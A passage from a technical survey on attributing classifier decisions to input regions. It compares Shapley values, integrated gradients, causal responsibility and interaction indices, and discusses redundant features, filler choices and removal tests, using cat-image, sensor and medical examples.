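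No three scores fit every row of the cat table, and Weiss Haddad and colleagues note that an exact fit is often impossible for real images too. Their method looks for the scores with the smallest squared errors over many randomly covered copies of the image, giving less weight to copies with more visible regions. If all seven non-empty combinations of the cat's regions are equally likely, and the method's smoothing terms are left out, the scores are about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.47. They total only 0.75, because the method gives up completeness for the whole image to fit the partly covered copies more closely.

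### Gradients and the values in between

Gradients need a function that is defined between "present" and "removed". Let a, b and c run from 0 (filler) to 1 (real content). A smooth function that agrees with the cat table at all eight corners is

f = c(a + b − ab).

The output's slope is c(1 − b) with respect to a, c(1 − a) with respect to b, and a + b − ab with respect to c. When all three values are 1, the gradient is 0, 0, 1, the same as leave-one-out. Both eyes get 0 because each saturates the output, so a small change in the other has no effect.

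*Integrated gradients* avoids the saturated point by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. The score of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where x is the input and x′ the baseline. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, uses 50 steps.

All three values equal t along the path from a baseline of zero. The slope for a is t(1 − t), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The slope for c is 2t − t², which averages 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The scores for a, b and c are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same as the Shapley values.

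The match arises because c(a + b − ab) equals the probability of "cat" when each region is present independently with probability a, b or c. When each region arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, eye A's arrival at time t changes the label only if the outline is already there (probability t) and the other eye isn't (probability 1 − t). The slope t(1 − t) is therefore the probability that A changes the label on arrival, and averaging it over all arrival times is equivalent to averaging over all orders.

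Other functions match the same truth table but give different attribution scores. One caps the combined evidence from the eyes at 1, and another uses only the evidence from the stronger eye.

| Function | Output when a, b and c are all ½ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(a + b − ab) | 0.375 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| c × min(1, a + b) | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| c × max(a, b), a ends slightly larger | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
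| c × max(a, b), b ends slightly larger | 0.25 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the input is a = 1, b = 0.99 and c = 1. Along the path to this input, a is always slightly larger than b, so max(a, b) equals a and the slope with respect to b is zero throughout. Eye A therefore gets half the credit and eye B gets none. Swapping the two readings swaps the scores, so a 1% difference determines which eye appears on the map.

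The Shapley values hardly change for this input, because eye B and the outline still produce an output of 0.99 without eye A. The values are 0.17 for eye A, 0.165 for eye B and 0.665 for the outline. The plain gradient does worse than integrated gradients here. It is 1 for eye A, 0 for eye B and 1 for the outline, which makes eye A look as important as the outline, although replacing eye A with filler lowers the output by only 0.01.

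These results break none of the rules that integrated gradients is meant to satisfy. Completeness holds in every row of the table. *Implementation invariance* requires equal scores only for networks that compute the same function, and the functions here agree at the corners but differ in between, as the second column shows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, proves that the method treats symmetric inputs alike. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this requirement applies only when the two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so it doesn't cover two eyes in a real photograph, whose pixels are never exactly the same.

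The 2017 paper has a similar example with min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, and the Shapley method gives each input half. The paper calls preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

The choice between methods is less subjective if the explanation is supposed to predict what happens when someone covers a region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the discrete sets that Shapley values average over with the continuous path of integrated gradients. That path usually brightens the photograph gradually from black, which produces dimmed images that covering regions never does. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) shows in two-dimensional examples that the function's behavior along the path can strongly influence the scores, even far from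 the input being explained, and calls these effects "shadows".

All these differences disappear on a linear model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) proves that leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced for saturated networks) all produce exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. Each method multiplies an input's weight by its value, so if the model splits weight arbitrarily between two copies of a sensor channel, all four methods split the credit in the same arbitrary way.

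### When either cause is enough

Leave-one-out closely resembles the *but-for* test in law, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a dry forest in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a lit match. If the fire needs both, each is a but-for cause. But if either is sufficient on its own, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have burned the forest down anyway.

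Halpern and Judea Pearl's original definition of an *actual cause* deals with this by applying the test in altered circumstances. If the arsonist had dropped no match, the lightning would have made the difference, so it counts as a cause. By the same argument, so does the match. Halpern's 2015 version only allows other events to be held at the values they actually had. Preventing the fire then requires removing both the lightning and the match, so the two together form one cause and each is part of it. Halpern sees merit in both versions. The older one calls each event a cause, as most people would, and the newer one distinguishes a fire that needed both events from a fire that needed only one.

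The eyes play the same role as the lightning and the match. Covering one region of a photograph doesn't alter the others, so holding the others at their actual values makes no difference. Under the 2015 definition, the actual causes of "cat" are {C} and {A, B}, which are also the classifier's minimal removal sets. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) base their account of image explanations on this definition.

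Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define the *degree of responsibility* of an event as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that event. If a candidate wins 11–0, five votes have to switch before any remaining vote for the winner is decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has responsibility 1.

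For the cat classifier, each eye scores 1/2 because it becomes decisive after one change, covering the other eye. The outline scores 1 because it is decisive from the start. A later version of the definition gives the same scores by dividing one by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains the region. For either eye that cause is {A, B}, which has two members, and for the outline it is {C}, which has one.

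These numbers total 2, because responsibility doesn't divide up a fixed amount. Responsibility can therefore distinguish the two rules that Shapley values could not. Two regions joined by "or" have responsibility 1/2 each, and two joined by "and" have 1 each. A score of 1 means that the region is necessary. A score between 0 and 1 means that the region is part of a larger removal set, but doesn't identify the other members. With four regions, "(A or B) and (C or D)" and "(A or C) and (B or D)" both give 1/2 to every region, although B can replace A only under the first rule.

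Responsibility also depends on how much of the model's inner workings the analysis includes. Halpern and the 2004 paper both use an example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, but only Suzy's rock hit it. In a causal model that records whose rock hit, Suzy has responsibility 1/2 and Billy has 0. A classifier could similarly look for the second eye only after failing to find the first. It would have the same truth table as a classifier that always looks for both, so covering regions would never reveal the difference.

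*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score with nearly the same name. The *sufficient responsibility* of a region is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. This amounts to measuring responsibility from the blank image, by counting the regions that have to be restored. The cat's minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, so all three regions score 1/2, and the scores no longer show that the outline, C, is necessary.

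The paper's procedure for scoring image pieces appears closer to the older definition. As described, it searches for the fewest pieces it must cover before covering one more changes the label. For the cat, this gives scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. A reader of a "responsibility map" therefore needs to know which of the two counts produced it.

### A score for the pair

Redundancy is a relation between regions, so a score for each pair can show it more directly than a score for each region. With the other regions held fixed, one such score is f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither). It is −1 for the two eyes when the outline is present. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls this score the *discrete derivative* and explains it as how much one region's contribution changes when the other is already present.

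The *Shapley interaction index* averages the discrete derivative over all sets T of the other regions, with weights |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) credits the definition to Murofushi and Soneda, who worked on decisions with several criteria. With three regions, each pair has two contexts (the third region absent or present), each with weight 1/2.

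| Pair | Third region absent | Third region present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |

The signs show that the eyes are redundant with each other and that each eye is synergistic with the outline, which cannot be seen from the Shapley values 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. *Faith-Shap* (2022) interprets the signs the same way and notes that the Banzhaf index, another common index, is also a weighted average of discrete derivatives.

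Averaging still loses information. The −1/2 averages a context in which the eyes are perfect substitutes with one in which neither has any effect. An index near zero could come from two regions that don't interact, or from two that are redundant in some contexts and synergistic in others.

A negative index also has more than one possible cause. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that interaction scores don't show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. For example, the index is −1 for both "A or B" (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) and "A and not B" (0 − 1 − 0 + 0). But when both regions are present, removing B changes nothing under the first rule and changes the output from 0 to 1 under the second. An index of −1 therefore doesn't prove that B duplicates A. The individual values of f distinguish the two cases, so it's worth keeping them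 along with the index.

### The smallest contribution instead of the average

The Shapley value gives a redundant region credit because it averages over contexts in which the other copy is missing. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, keep the contexts but take the minimum contribution instead of the average:

min over S of [f(S with i) − f(S)].

A feature gets a positive score only if it adds something in every context, including when all the other features are already known.

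A chain of three features, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, shows how Shapley values differ from minimum contributions. Each variable after X₁ is the previous one plus independent noise, and the value of a set of features is how much of the variation in Y it explains. If X₁ and every noise term have variance 1, then X₁ alone explains 1 unit, X₂ alone 2 and X₃ alone 3. Once X₃ is known, the other two add nothing, so only X₃ is needed. But when the features are added in the order X₁, X₂, X₃, each adds 1. Averaging over all six orders gives Shapley values of 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. The minimum contributions over the same orders are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly identifies X₃ as the only feature needed.

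This depends on a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call *null monotonicity*, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. They prove that, under this condition, the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero. For prediction from data, they derive the condition by assuming that the outcome doesn't influence any of the features and that no dependence between variables disappears through accidental cancellation.

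The cat classifier violates the condition when the method explains one photograph. Eye A adds 0 on its own but 1 once the outline is present. Likewise, the outline adds 0 on its own but 1 once an eye is present.

| Region | Added to nothing | Added to one other region | Added to both others | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 to B, 1 to C | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 to A, 1 to C | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 to A, 1 to B | 1 | 0 |

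All three minimum scores are 0, including that of the outline, which is necessary and has a leave-one-out score of 1. The condition fails because of the synergy between the outline and the eyes, which makes every region useless alone. The "or" doesn't cause the failure, since the condition holds when the outline is always present and only the eyes vary. Whole photographs passed through a classifier probably break the condition often, because a single small patch on a blank background rarely produces any label with confidence.

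If two useful features are identical, MinShap drops both, because each adds nothing once the other is known and so has a minimum contribution of 0. Zheng and Raskutti equate the features with positive scores with the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features, but they assume that this set is unique, and exact copies violate that assumption. A zero from MinShap or leave-one-out shows at most that a feature can be removed by itself, not that all the features with a zero can be removed together.

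### More copies, smaller scores

Each interchangeable region's score shrinks as more copies are added. If the cat's two eyes are replaced with k patches, any one of which completes the cat when the outline is present, a patch gets Shapley credit only when the outline comes first and that patch second among the k + 1 regions. This happens in one of every k(k + 1) orders. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for the smooth version of the rule.

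| Number of patches k | Leave-one-out, each patch | Shapley, each patch | Shapley, all patches | Shapley, outline | Responsibility, each patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/30 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/110 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/10 |

A patch's leave-one-out score falls to zero once there is a second interchangeable patch. Its responsibility declines more gradually, to 1/k with k interchangeable patches, while the outline's responsibility stays at 1. The interaction index doesn't help much with large groups, because its value for each pair of patches is −1/(k(k − 1)), or about −0.01 with ten patches.

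Adding up the scores of the copies is a common remedy, but it works only in some cases. If the model follows a pure "or" rule with no outline, each of k copies has a Shapley value of 1/k, so the sum stays at 1. In the table, the sum falls from 1/2 to 1/11 as copies are added, although a patch is still as necessary as the outline. Here, only merging the patches into a single region before computing Shapley values removes the effect of the copies. The merged region and the outline then get 1/2 each, however many copies there are.

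Dilution misleads people most when they look only at the highest scores. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to its score if at least one of k copies of the same piece of evidence is present, 0.3 if region P is present, and 0.2 if region Q is present. It outputs "yes" when the total is at least 0.8. Because the score is the sum of these three parts, the Shapley values are 0.3 for P, 0.2 for Q, and 1/k for each copy.

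With two copies, each scores 0.5 and they are the top two regions, but with six copies, each scores only 0.17 and the top two are P and Q. The model uses the evidence in the same way in both cases, and only the number of copies differs. P and Q together reach only 0.5, which means "no", whereas any single copy reaches 1.0, which is enough for "yes". With six copies, the top two therefore include no region that the decision needed and leave out all six that could have produced it.

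### Tests with duplicated features

Recent experiments with copied columns show the same splitting in trained models. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) duplicated one axis of a motion sensor in the kind of data used to recognize human activities. All three standard attribution methods they tested spread the credit over both columns.

| Method | Original axis | Copy |
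|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the last row, random scores produced an even split too, so an even split means little by itself. The pairs of numbers also don't measure dilution, which would require the axis's score before it gained a copy.

Sengupta and colleagues propose a more general test, in which merging two redundant features into one should not change the explanation. They measure any change as drift and convert it to a reliability score of 1/(1 + drift). On brain recordings, activity data and Norwegian electricity loads, drift was 0.97–1.00 for integrated gradients and 0.76–0.98 for SHAP, so both had reliability scores of roughly one half.

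These results partly reflect how the test merges copies. It deletes one copy's score from the original explanation instead of adding it to the remaining feature's score. For a pure "or" rule with two copies, each copy has a Shapley value of 1/2 before merging, and the remaining feature has a value of 1 afterwards. Adding the two original values would give 1 and no drift, but deleting one leaves 1/2, which counts as a failure. The best-performing method, which Sengupta and colleagues describe as dependence-aware, had exactly zero drift, but they state that this is true by construction, so the result is not evidence that the method describes the model better.

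*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) found that four sensor columns in an existing water-quality dataset each had five altered copies, made by multiplying the readings by a random factor or adding noise. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, spread importance arbitrarily among the copies, so the ranking of individual columns was unstable. *AquaSense-ICS* therefore added up the Shapley scores of each column and its copies. Temperature accounted for 50.1% of the total, dissolved solids for 33.0%, gas resistance for 9.4% and humidity for 7.2%. Four other columns, with chlorine and turbidity readings, had no copies and together accounted for the remaining 0.3%.

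After the audit removed the 20 copies and trained a new forest, the four sensors kept the same order, and the paper concludes that results for groups are stable even though results for single columns are not. The amounts were less stable than the order. The chlorine and turbidity columns went from a combined score of 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.023 each, and temperature's share fell to between 42% and 44%. The copies may have been drawing credit away from the columns that had no copies. But the audit also switched methods of computing Shapley values for trees between the two measurements, so the effect of the copies can't be separated from the effect of the method.

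## What is put in place of a removed region

Every rule for dividing credit starts from f(S), the output when only the regions in S are kept. A model with a fixed-size input needs something in place of the removed regions, so f(S) depends on this filler as well as on the model. The filler can also determine whether correlated regions look redundant. Removing a region will seem to make no difference if the filler restores what the region contained, but even a patch of background can look necessary if the filler disturbs the model.

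### Constants and blur

The simplest filler is a constant, such as black, zero or the average of the data. It takes one run of the model per combination of regions, but no constant reliably represents missing information. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With zero as the filler, the gender score for the same man is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the predictions are identical. Filling with the average avoids this, but the average gender is half male and half female, a value that no row contains.

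A constant also gives no credit to a region that already matches it. Black filler leaves a black cat's fur unchanged, so the fur scores zero even if the classifier relies on it. Covert and colleagues add that a model can't distinguish a missing value from a real one if the constant also occurs in the data. They suggest using a value that never occurs in the data, or adding an input that marks which features are missing, but a model has to learn either convention during training.

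Blurring a region removes detail but leaves rough shapes and colors. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurred whole photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and could still roughly tell by eye what many of them showed. If blurring a region doesn't change the model's label, the region may be unnecessary, or the blur may have left its evidence in place.

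Filling each segment of an image with its own average color has the same weakness. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this method with using six fixed colors and with using a random color for each segment, and found that the average color hid the least from the classifier. The problem worsened with more segments, because small segments are nearly uniform in color and their averages are close to the original.

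### Draws from the data and predictions from the rest

A *marginal* filler takes the missing values from other examples in the data and averages the output over many draws:

f(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Here x_S is the real content of the kept regions, and X_rest is a random draw for the removed ones. Values drawn from the same example are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the kept regions. For example, a tall adult's height can end up next to a small child's weight.

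A *conditional* filler draws only values that are plausible given what remains:

f(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two agree in general only when the features are independent, so the survey recommends that researchers report which one they used.

Conditional averages are much harder to estimate than marginal averages, which are easy to estimate from random rows of the data. For example, if a person is 5.879 feet tall, the data may include nobody else of exactly that height. Accepting anyone within 0.025 feet gives more matches, but they run out again as more features are known. Other methods assume a normal distribution, train a generative model to supply the missing values, or train a second model to predict the first one's output from partial inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* favors the last two, but warns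 that their accuracy is hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown except in very simple cases.

For images, a generative model can fill in the missing area. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The method works in patches of 16 pixels, because the generator handles scattered single pixels poorly, and it leaves out classes that the generator can't draw. It also never replaces more than half of the image, because beyond that point the generator often produced the classifier's second-choice label just by adding another object.

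Good inpainting also has a drawback for studying redundancy, because it can restore the feature that was removed. If someone covers one eye in a photograph of a cat, the most plausible content for the gap is an eye.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) uses a filler that needs less computation. It estimates missing pixels from the surrounding ones and adds noise. This is meant to hide which pixels are missing, because the outline of a removed area can itself reveal the class (a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird). When half the pixels in small photographs were replaced, a network trained to find the replacements had much more trouble with the noisy estimates than with a fixed value.

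### An exact copy that the model ignores

Suppose a model outputs the reading of channel A and ignores channel B, which is always an exact copy of A. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through this case for readings that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both channels read 1, the outputs are as follows.

| Channels kept | Output with marginal filler | Output with conditional filler |
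|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when B alone remains. The marginal filler sets A to 1 half of the time, regardless of B. The conditional filler always sets A to 1, because no other value of A occurs with B = 1.

The Shapley values divide the difference between this output and the average output, which is 1 − ½ = ½. With the marginal filler, A gets the full ½ and B gets zero. With the conditional filler, each channel adds ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets ¼.

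The choice of filler also affects which channels are necessary or sufficient. Suppose the model raises an alarm when its output exceeds 0.75. With the marginal filler, removing A turns the alarm off, so A is necessary and {A} is the only minimal sufficient set. With the conditional filler, the alarm stays on when either channel is removed, so {A} and {B} are both minimal sufficient sets. The model doesn't use B. The channels look interchangeable because the conditional filler infers A from B, which makes redundancy in the data look like redundancy in the model.

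The duplicated channel discussed earlier, where any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly, shows what each method can detect. For a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare this formula with the conditional version in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Both readings here are ½ above average, so each channel's marginal value is half its weight.

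| Weights on A and B | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| (½, ½) | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| (2, −1) | 1 and −½ | ¼ and ¼ |

The conditional values are the same in every row because the three models give the same output whenever the channels agree, and the conditional filler always fills in values that agree across channels. An engineer can't tell from these scores which sensor the model depends on.

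A channel that the model ignores still gets partial credit if it is an imperfect copy of one the model uses. If the two channels are normally distributed with the same spread and correlation ρ, and both are one unit above average, the ignored channel B gets a conditional value of ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.9, B gets 0.45 and A gets 0.55.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each as ongoing.

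Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that replacements for removed inputs should be drawn from their marginal distribution, regardless of the values of the inputs that remain. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the real quantities they represent. Changing one input doesn't change another, even when the real quantities are closely correlated, so we should measure the effect of an input by changing it and holding the others fixed.

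They also object that an input the model doesn't use should get no credit. Shapley values guarantee this only for inputs that never change f(S), and an input the model doesn't use can still change f(S). In the copy example, adding B to the empty set raises f(S) from ½ to 1 under the conditional filler, so B gets credit. SHAP, the popular software for Shapley values, began with the conditional definition and used marginal draws to approximate it. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition.

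Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of Shapley value on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by one kind, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the size of its marginal value. The experiment shows that marginal values are suited to predicting the effect of changing one entry at a time, but a real applicant who pays off a loan may change several at once.

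The best argument for conditional values is that marginal draws create inputs unlike the training data, and training does not constrain how a model behaves on those. The models with weights (1, 0) and (2, −1) give the same output whenever the channels agree, so the difference in their marginal values reflects behavior that nobody will observe as long as the copies stay exact. According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a dishonest developer can also exploit this by building a model whose behavior on altered inputs hides its use of race or gender.

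Conditional values also suit a scientist who cares more about the data than about one model. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso to these data. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

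But an elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso, did about as well with marginal values. It spreads weight over correlated genes during training, so the attribution method doesn't have to. Changing the model was the better solution for this purpose, because the elastic net took seconds to fit, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

A second example from Chen and colleagues shows an advantage and a drawback of conditional values. Their model predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without using body mass index (BMI). BMI had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it is correlated with the features that the model did use. The same effect could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a protected characteristic that its developers left out, although Chen and colleagues note that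 a simple correlation analysis can find these too. However, adding BMI to the explanation lowered the relative importance of the other features, so the scores depend partly on which unused features the analyst includes.

Each side is right about a different question. Marginal values measure how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed, which matters if a sensor fails. Conditional values measure how much can be inferred about the output from a region, including what can be inferred through other regions. If two regions look interchangeable only under a conditional filler, that isn't evidence that the model would still work if either one were lost.

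Marginal values still depend on which dataset they are drawn from. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on two datasets with the same labelling rule. The two features were uncorrelated in one dataset and correlated in the other, and the SHAP scores were smaller in the correlated case. When the researchers kept the network trained on correlated data but took the comparison examples from the uncorrelated data, the scores rose almost to their values in the uncorrelated case, so the correlation had changed the filler rather than what the network had learned.

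### Fillers that change the prediction

Jain and colleagues use the term *missingness bias* for errors that come from the filler itself. When they covered patches of ImageNet photographs with black squares, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The label often changed even when the squares covered the least relevant parts first. With a quarter of the image covered, most of the new labels had little to do with the photograph. A removal test with this filler would therefore count much of the background as necessary.

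The bias carries over into attribution maps. LIME, a widely used method, covers random parts of an image many times and fits a linear model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight filler colors and compared the top-scoring regions for every pair of colors. For the ResNet, the maps agreed little more than random maps would. Covering the regions LIME scored highest also changed the predicted label about as often as covering regions ranked by random scores.

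Some models need no filler. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a list, so one can leave patches off the list. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually kept its label or gave a related one. When they used black squares on both models instead, the transformer was still much less biased than the ResNet, so part of its advantage came from the model and not from leaving out the filler. Training the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced its bias, but this produces a new model, whose explanations may not apply to the old one.

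Vision transformers can still misclassify images when black squares replace removed regions. In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but the label changes to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumor is still visible. In a removal test, those irrelevant parts would look necessary for "tumor". For a healthy patient's scan, the same bias could make almost any small region look sufficient for "healthy".

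Their study, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, measured this bias on eight medical datasets. It used a vision transformer for three sets of images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B for two sets of exam questions, and decision trees for three tables of patient data. The researchers removed up to 15/16 of each image and up to nine-tenths of each text or table row. They filled the gaps with black patches in images, a placeholder word in text, and column averages in tables. They then compared how often each model predicted each class before and after the removals, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match.

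On one of the image datasets, the unmodified model had a bias of 0.170. If two classes are equally common and the divergence uses natural logarithms, a model that chose one of them 78% of the time would have about this bias. After retraining on inputs with about half of their features removed, the models had the following biases.

| Data | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.0007 |
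| Chest X-rays | 0.027 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.022 |
| Exam questions (two datasets) | 0.170 and 0.152 |
| Patient tables (three datasets) | 0.006 to 0.007 |

Other remedies were less reliable. Changing the filler, for example from black to the average pixel value, had inconsistent effects. On two of the patient tables, the decision trees' built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse, so a model that accepts missing inputs can still be biased by them.

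Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs less computation than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear adjustment to its output scores. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, without harming accuracy on complete inputs. But it fits the adjustment to reproduce the original label from the altered input, even when the removed part contained the evidence for that label. It could therefore preserve a label that the remaining regions no longer support, and make the removed regions look less necessary than they were. The bias measure might not reveal this, because it compares only overall class frequencies.

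Fillers affect a model's confidence as well as its predicted labels. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. This is a problem for any definition of sufficiency that requires the model to keep, say, 90% of its original confidence.

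Comparisons of attribution methods have the same problem. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, report that benchmarks with different fillers, from average values to inpainting, can rank the same methods in contradictory ways. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found the same sensitivity in medical images. It also included a reference map with no scores outside the area known to be relevant, which ought to do well in any sound test. The map wasn't consistently among the best, and the researchers concluded that removal tests did not meaningfully measure attribution quality in their setting.

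Synthetic images avoid the need for a filler. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial birds from which an experimenter can remove whole body parts. This gives a clean test of an attribution method, but parts can't be removed this way from an ordinary photograph.

### Can pixels be treated as independent?

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, fill removed areas with a fixed color and assume that pixels are causally independent. They admit that this assumption may seem far-fetched, since a cat's ear usually has a cat's eye near it, but they argue that objects in the real world can block any part of a view. If something hides the ear, the pixels that show the eye stay the same, and the image is still valid.

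The argument works for causal independence, which is what the definitions require, and it justifies covering one region while the others keep their actual values. But the pixels are still statistically dependent, because the ear helps to predict the eye, so marginal and conditional fillers will still differ.

Filling a removed region with a fixed color is not neutral. A photograph covered with colored patches may be valid, but it is unlike most of the photographs used to train classifiers, and Jain and colleagues' ResNet classified such an image as a crossword puzzle. Real obstructions also add evidence, since a hand that hides part of a cat is itself visible in the image.

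Chockler and colleagues limit the assumption to images and warn that it may give inaccurate results for tabular or spectral data. In a table, one column can be calculated from others. BMI is weight divided by height squared, so changing someone's weight while keeping their height and BMI describes a person who can't exist. In a spectrum, there is often nothing that blocks one band and leaves the next untouched, the way an object can block part of an image.

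Equipment faults are an exception, because a broken detector can disable one channel while the rest keep working. The natural filler is then whatever the broken channel sends. The regions should also match the parts that can fail. In an electrocardiogram, the left-arm electrode contributes to both lead I and lead III, so a test of a loose left-arm electrode has to alter both leads together.

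## Removal tests for necessary and sufficient regions

After choosing a filler, a tester can check a heat map by removal in four ways. They can remove one region and keep everything else, remove all the highlighted regions together, keep only the highlighted regions, or remove or restore regions cumulatively in order of their scores. These tests use different combinations of regions, so they often give different results for the same map when regions are redundant.

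### Four tests on one photograph

In the cat photograph, A and B are the eyes, C is the face outline, and D is the wallpaper, which the classifier ignores. The table gives the results of the first three tests for six sets of regions that a map might highlight.

| Highlighted set | Regions whose removal alone changes the label | Label after removing the whole set | Label when only the set remains |
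|---|---|---|---|
| {D} | none | cat | not cat |
| {A} | none | cat | not cat |
| {C} | C | not cat | not cat |
| {A, B} | none | not cat | not cat |
| {A, C} | C | not cat | cat |
| {A, B, C} | C | not cat | cat |

Removing one region at a time shows that only C is necessary. The rows for {A} and {D} are identical, so none of the three tests can distinguish a single eye from the wallpaper.

Removing the whole set can reveal redundancy inside it, as the row for {A, B} shows. If the label stays the same, as it does for {A}, the remaining regions are sufficient. A changed label is weaker evidence for the map, because removing any set that contains C, including {C, D}, changes the label. The test therefore doesn't show that every region in the set contributed.

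Keeping only the highlighted set, often called a preservation test, shows whether the set is sufficient. Both {A, C} and {A, B, C} are, so the test doesn't penalize a superfluous eye, and finding a set without superfluous regions takes a search. (Removing a set is the same operation as keeping only its complement, so removing {A, C} also tests whether {B, D} is sufficient.)

The set {A, C} passes both the joint removal and preservation tests, but it leaves out eye B, which could have replaced A. A map can therefore score perfectly on both tests and still omit a relevant region.

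### Deletion and insertion curves

The cumulative test checks the ranking of the regions. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two versions of it. If Tₖ is the set of the k highest-scoring regions out of n, the *deletion curve* plots f(N without Tₖ) as k rises from 0 to n, and the *insertion curve* plots f(Tₖ). The usual summary is the area under the curve. With h(k) as the height of either curve after k steps,

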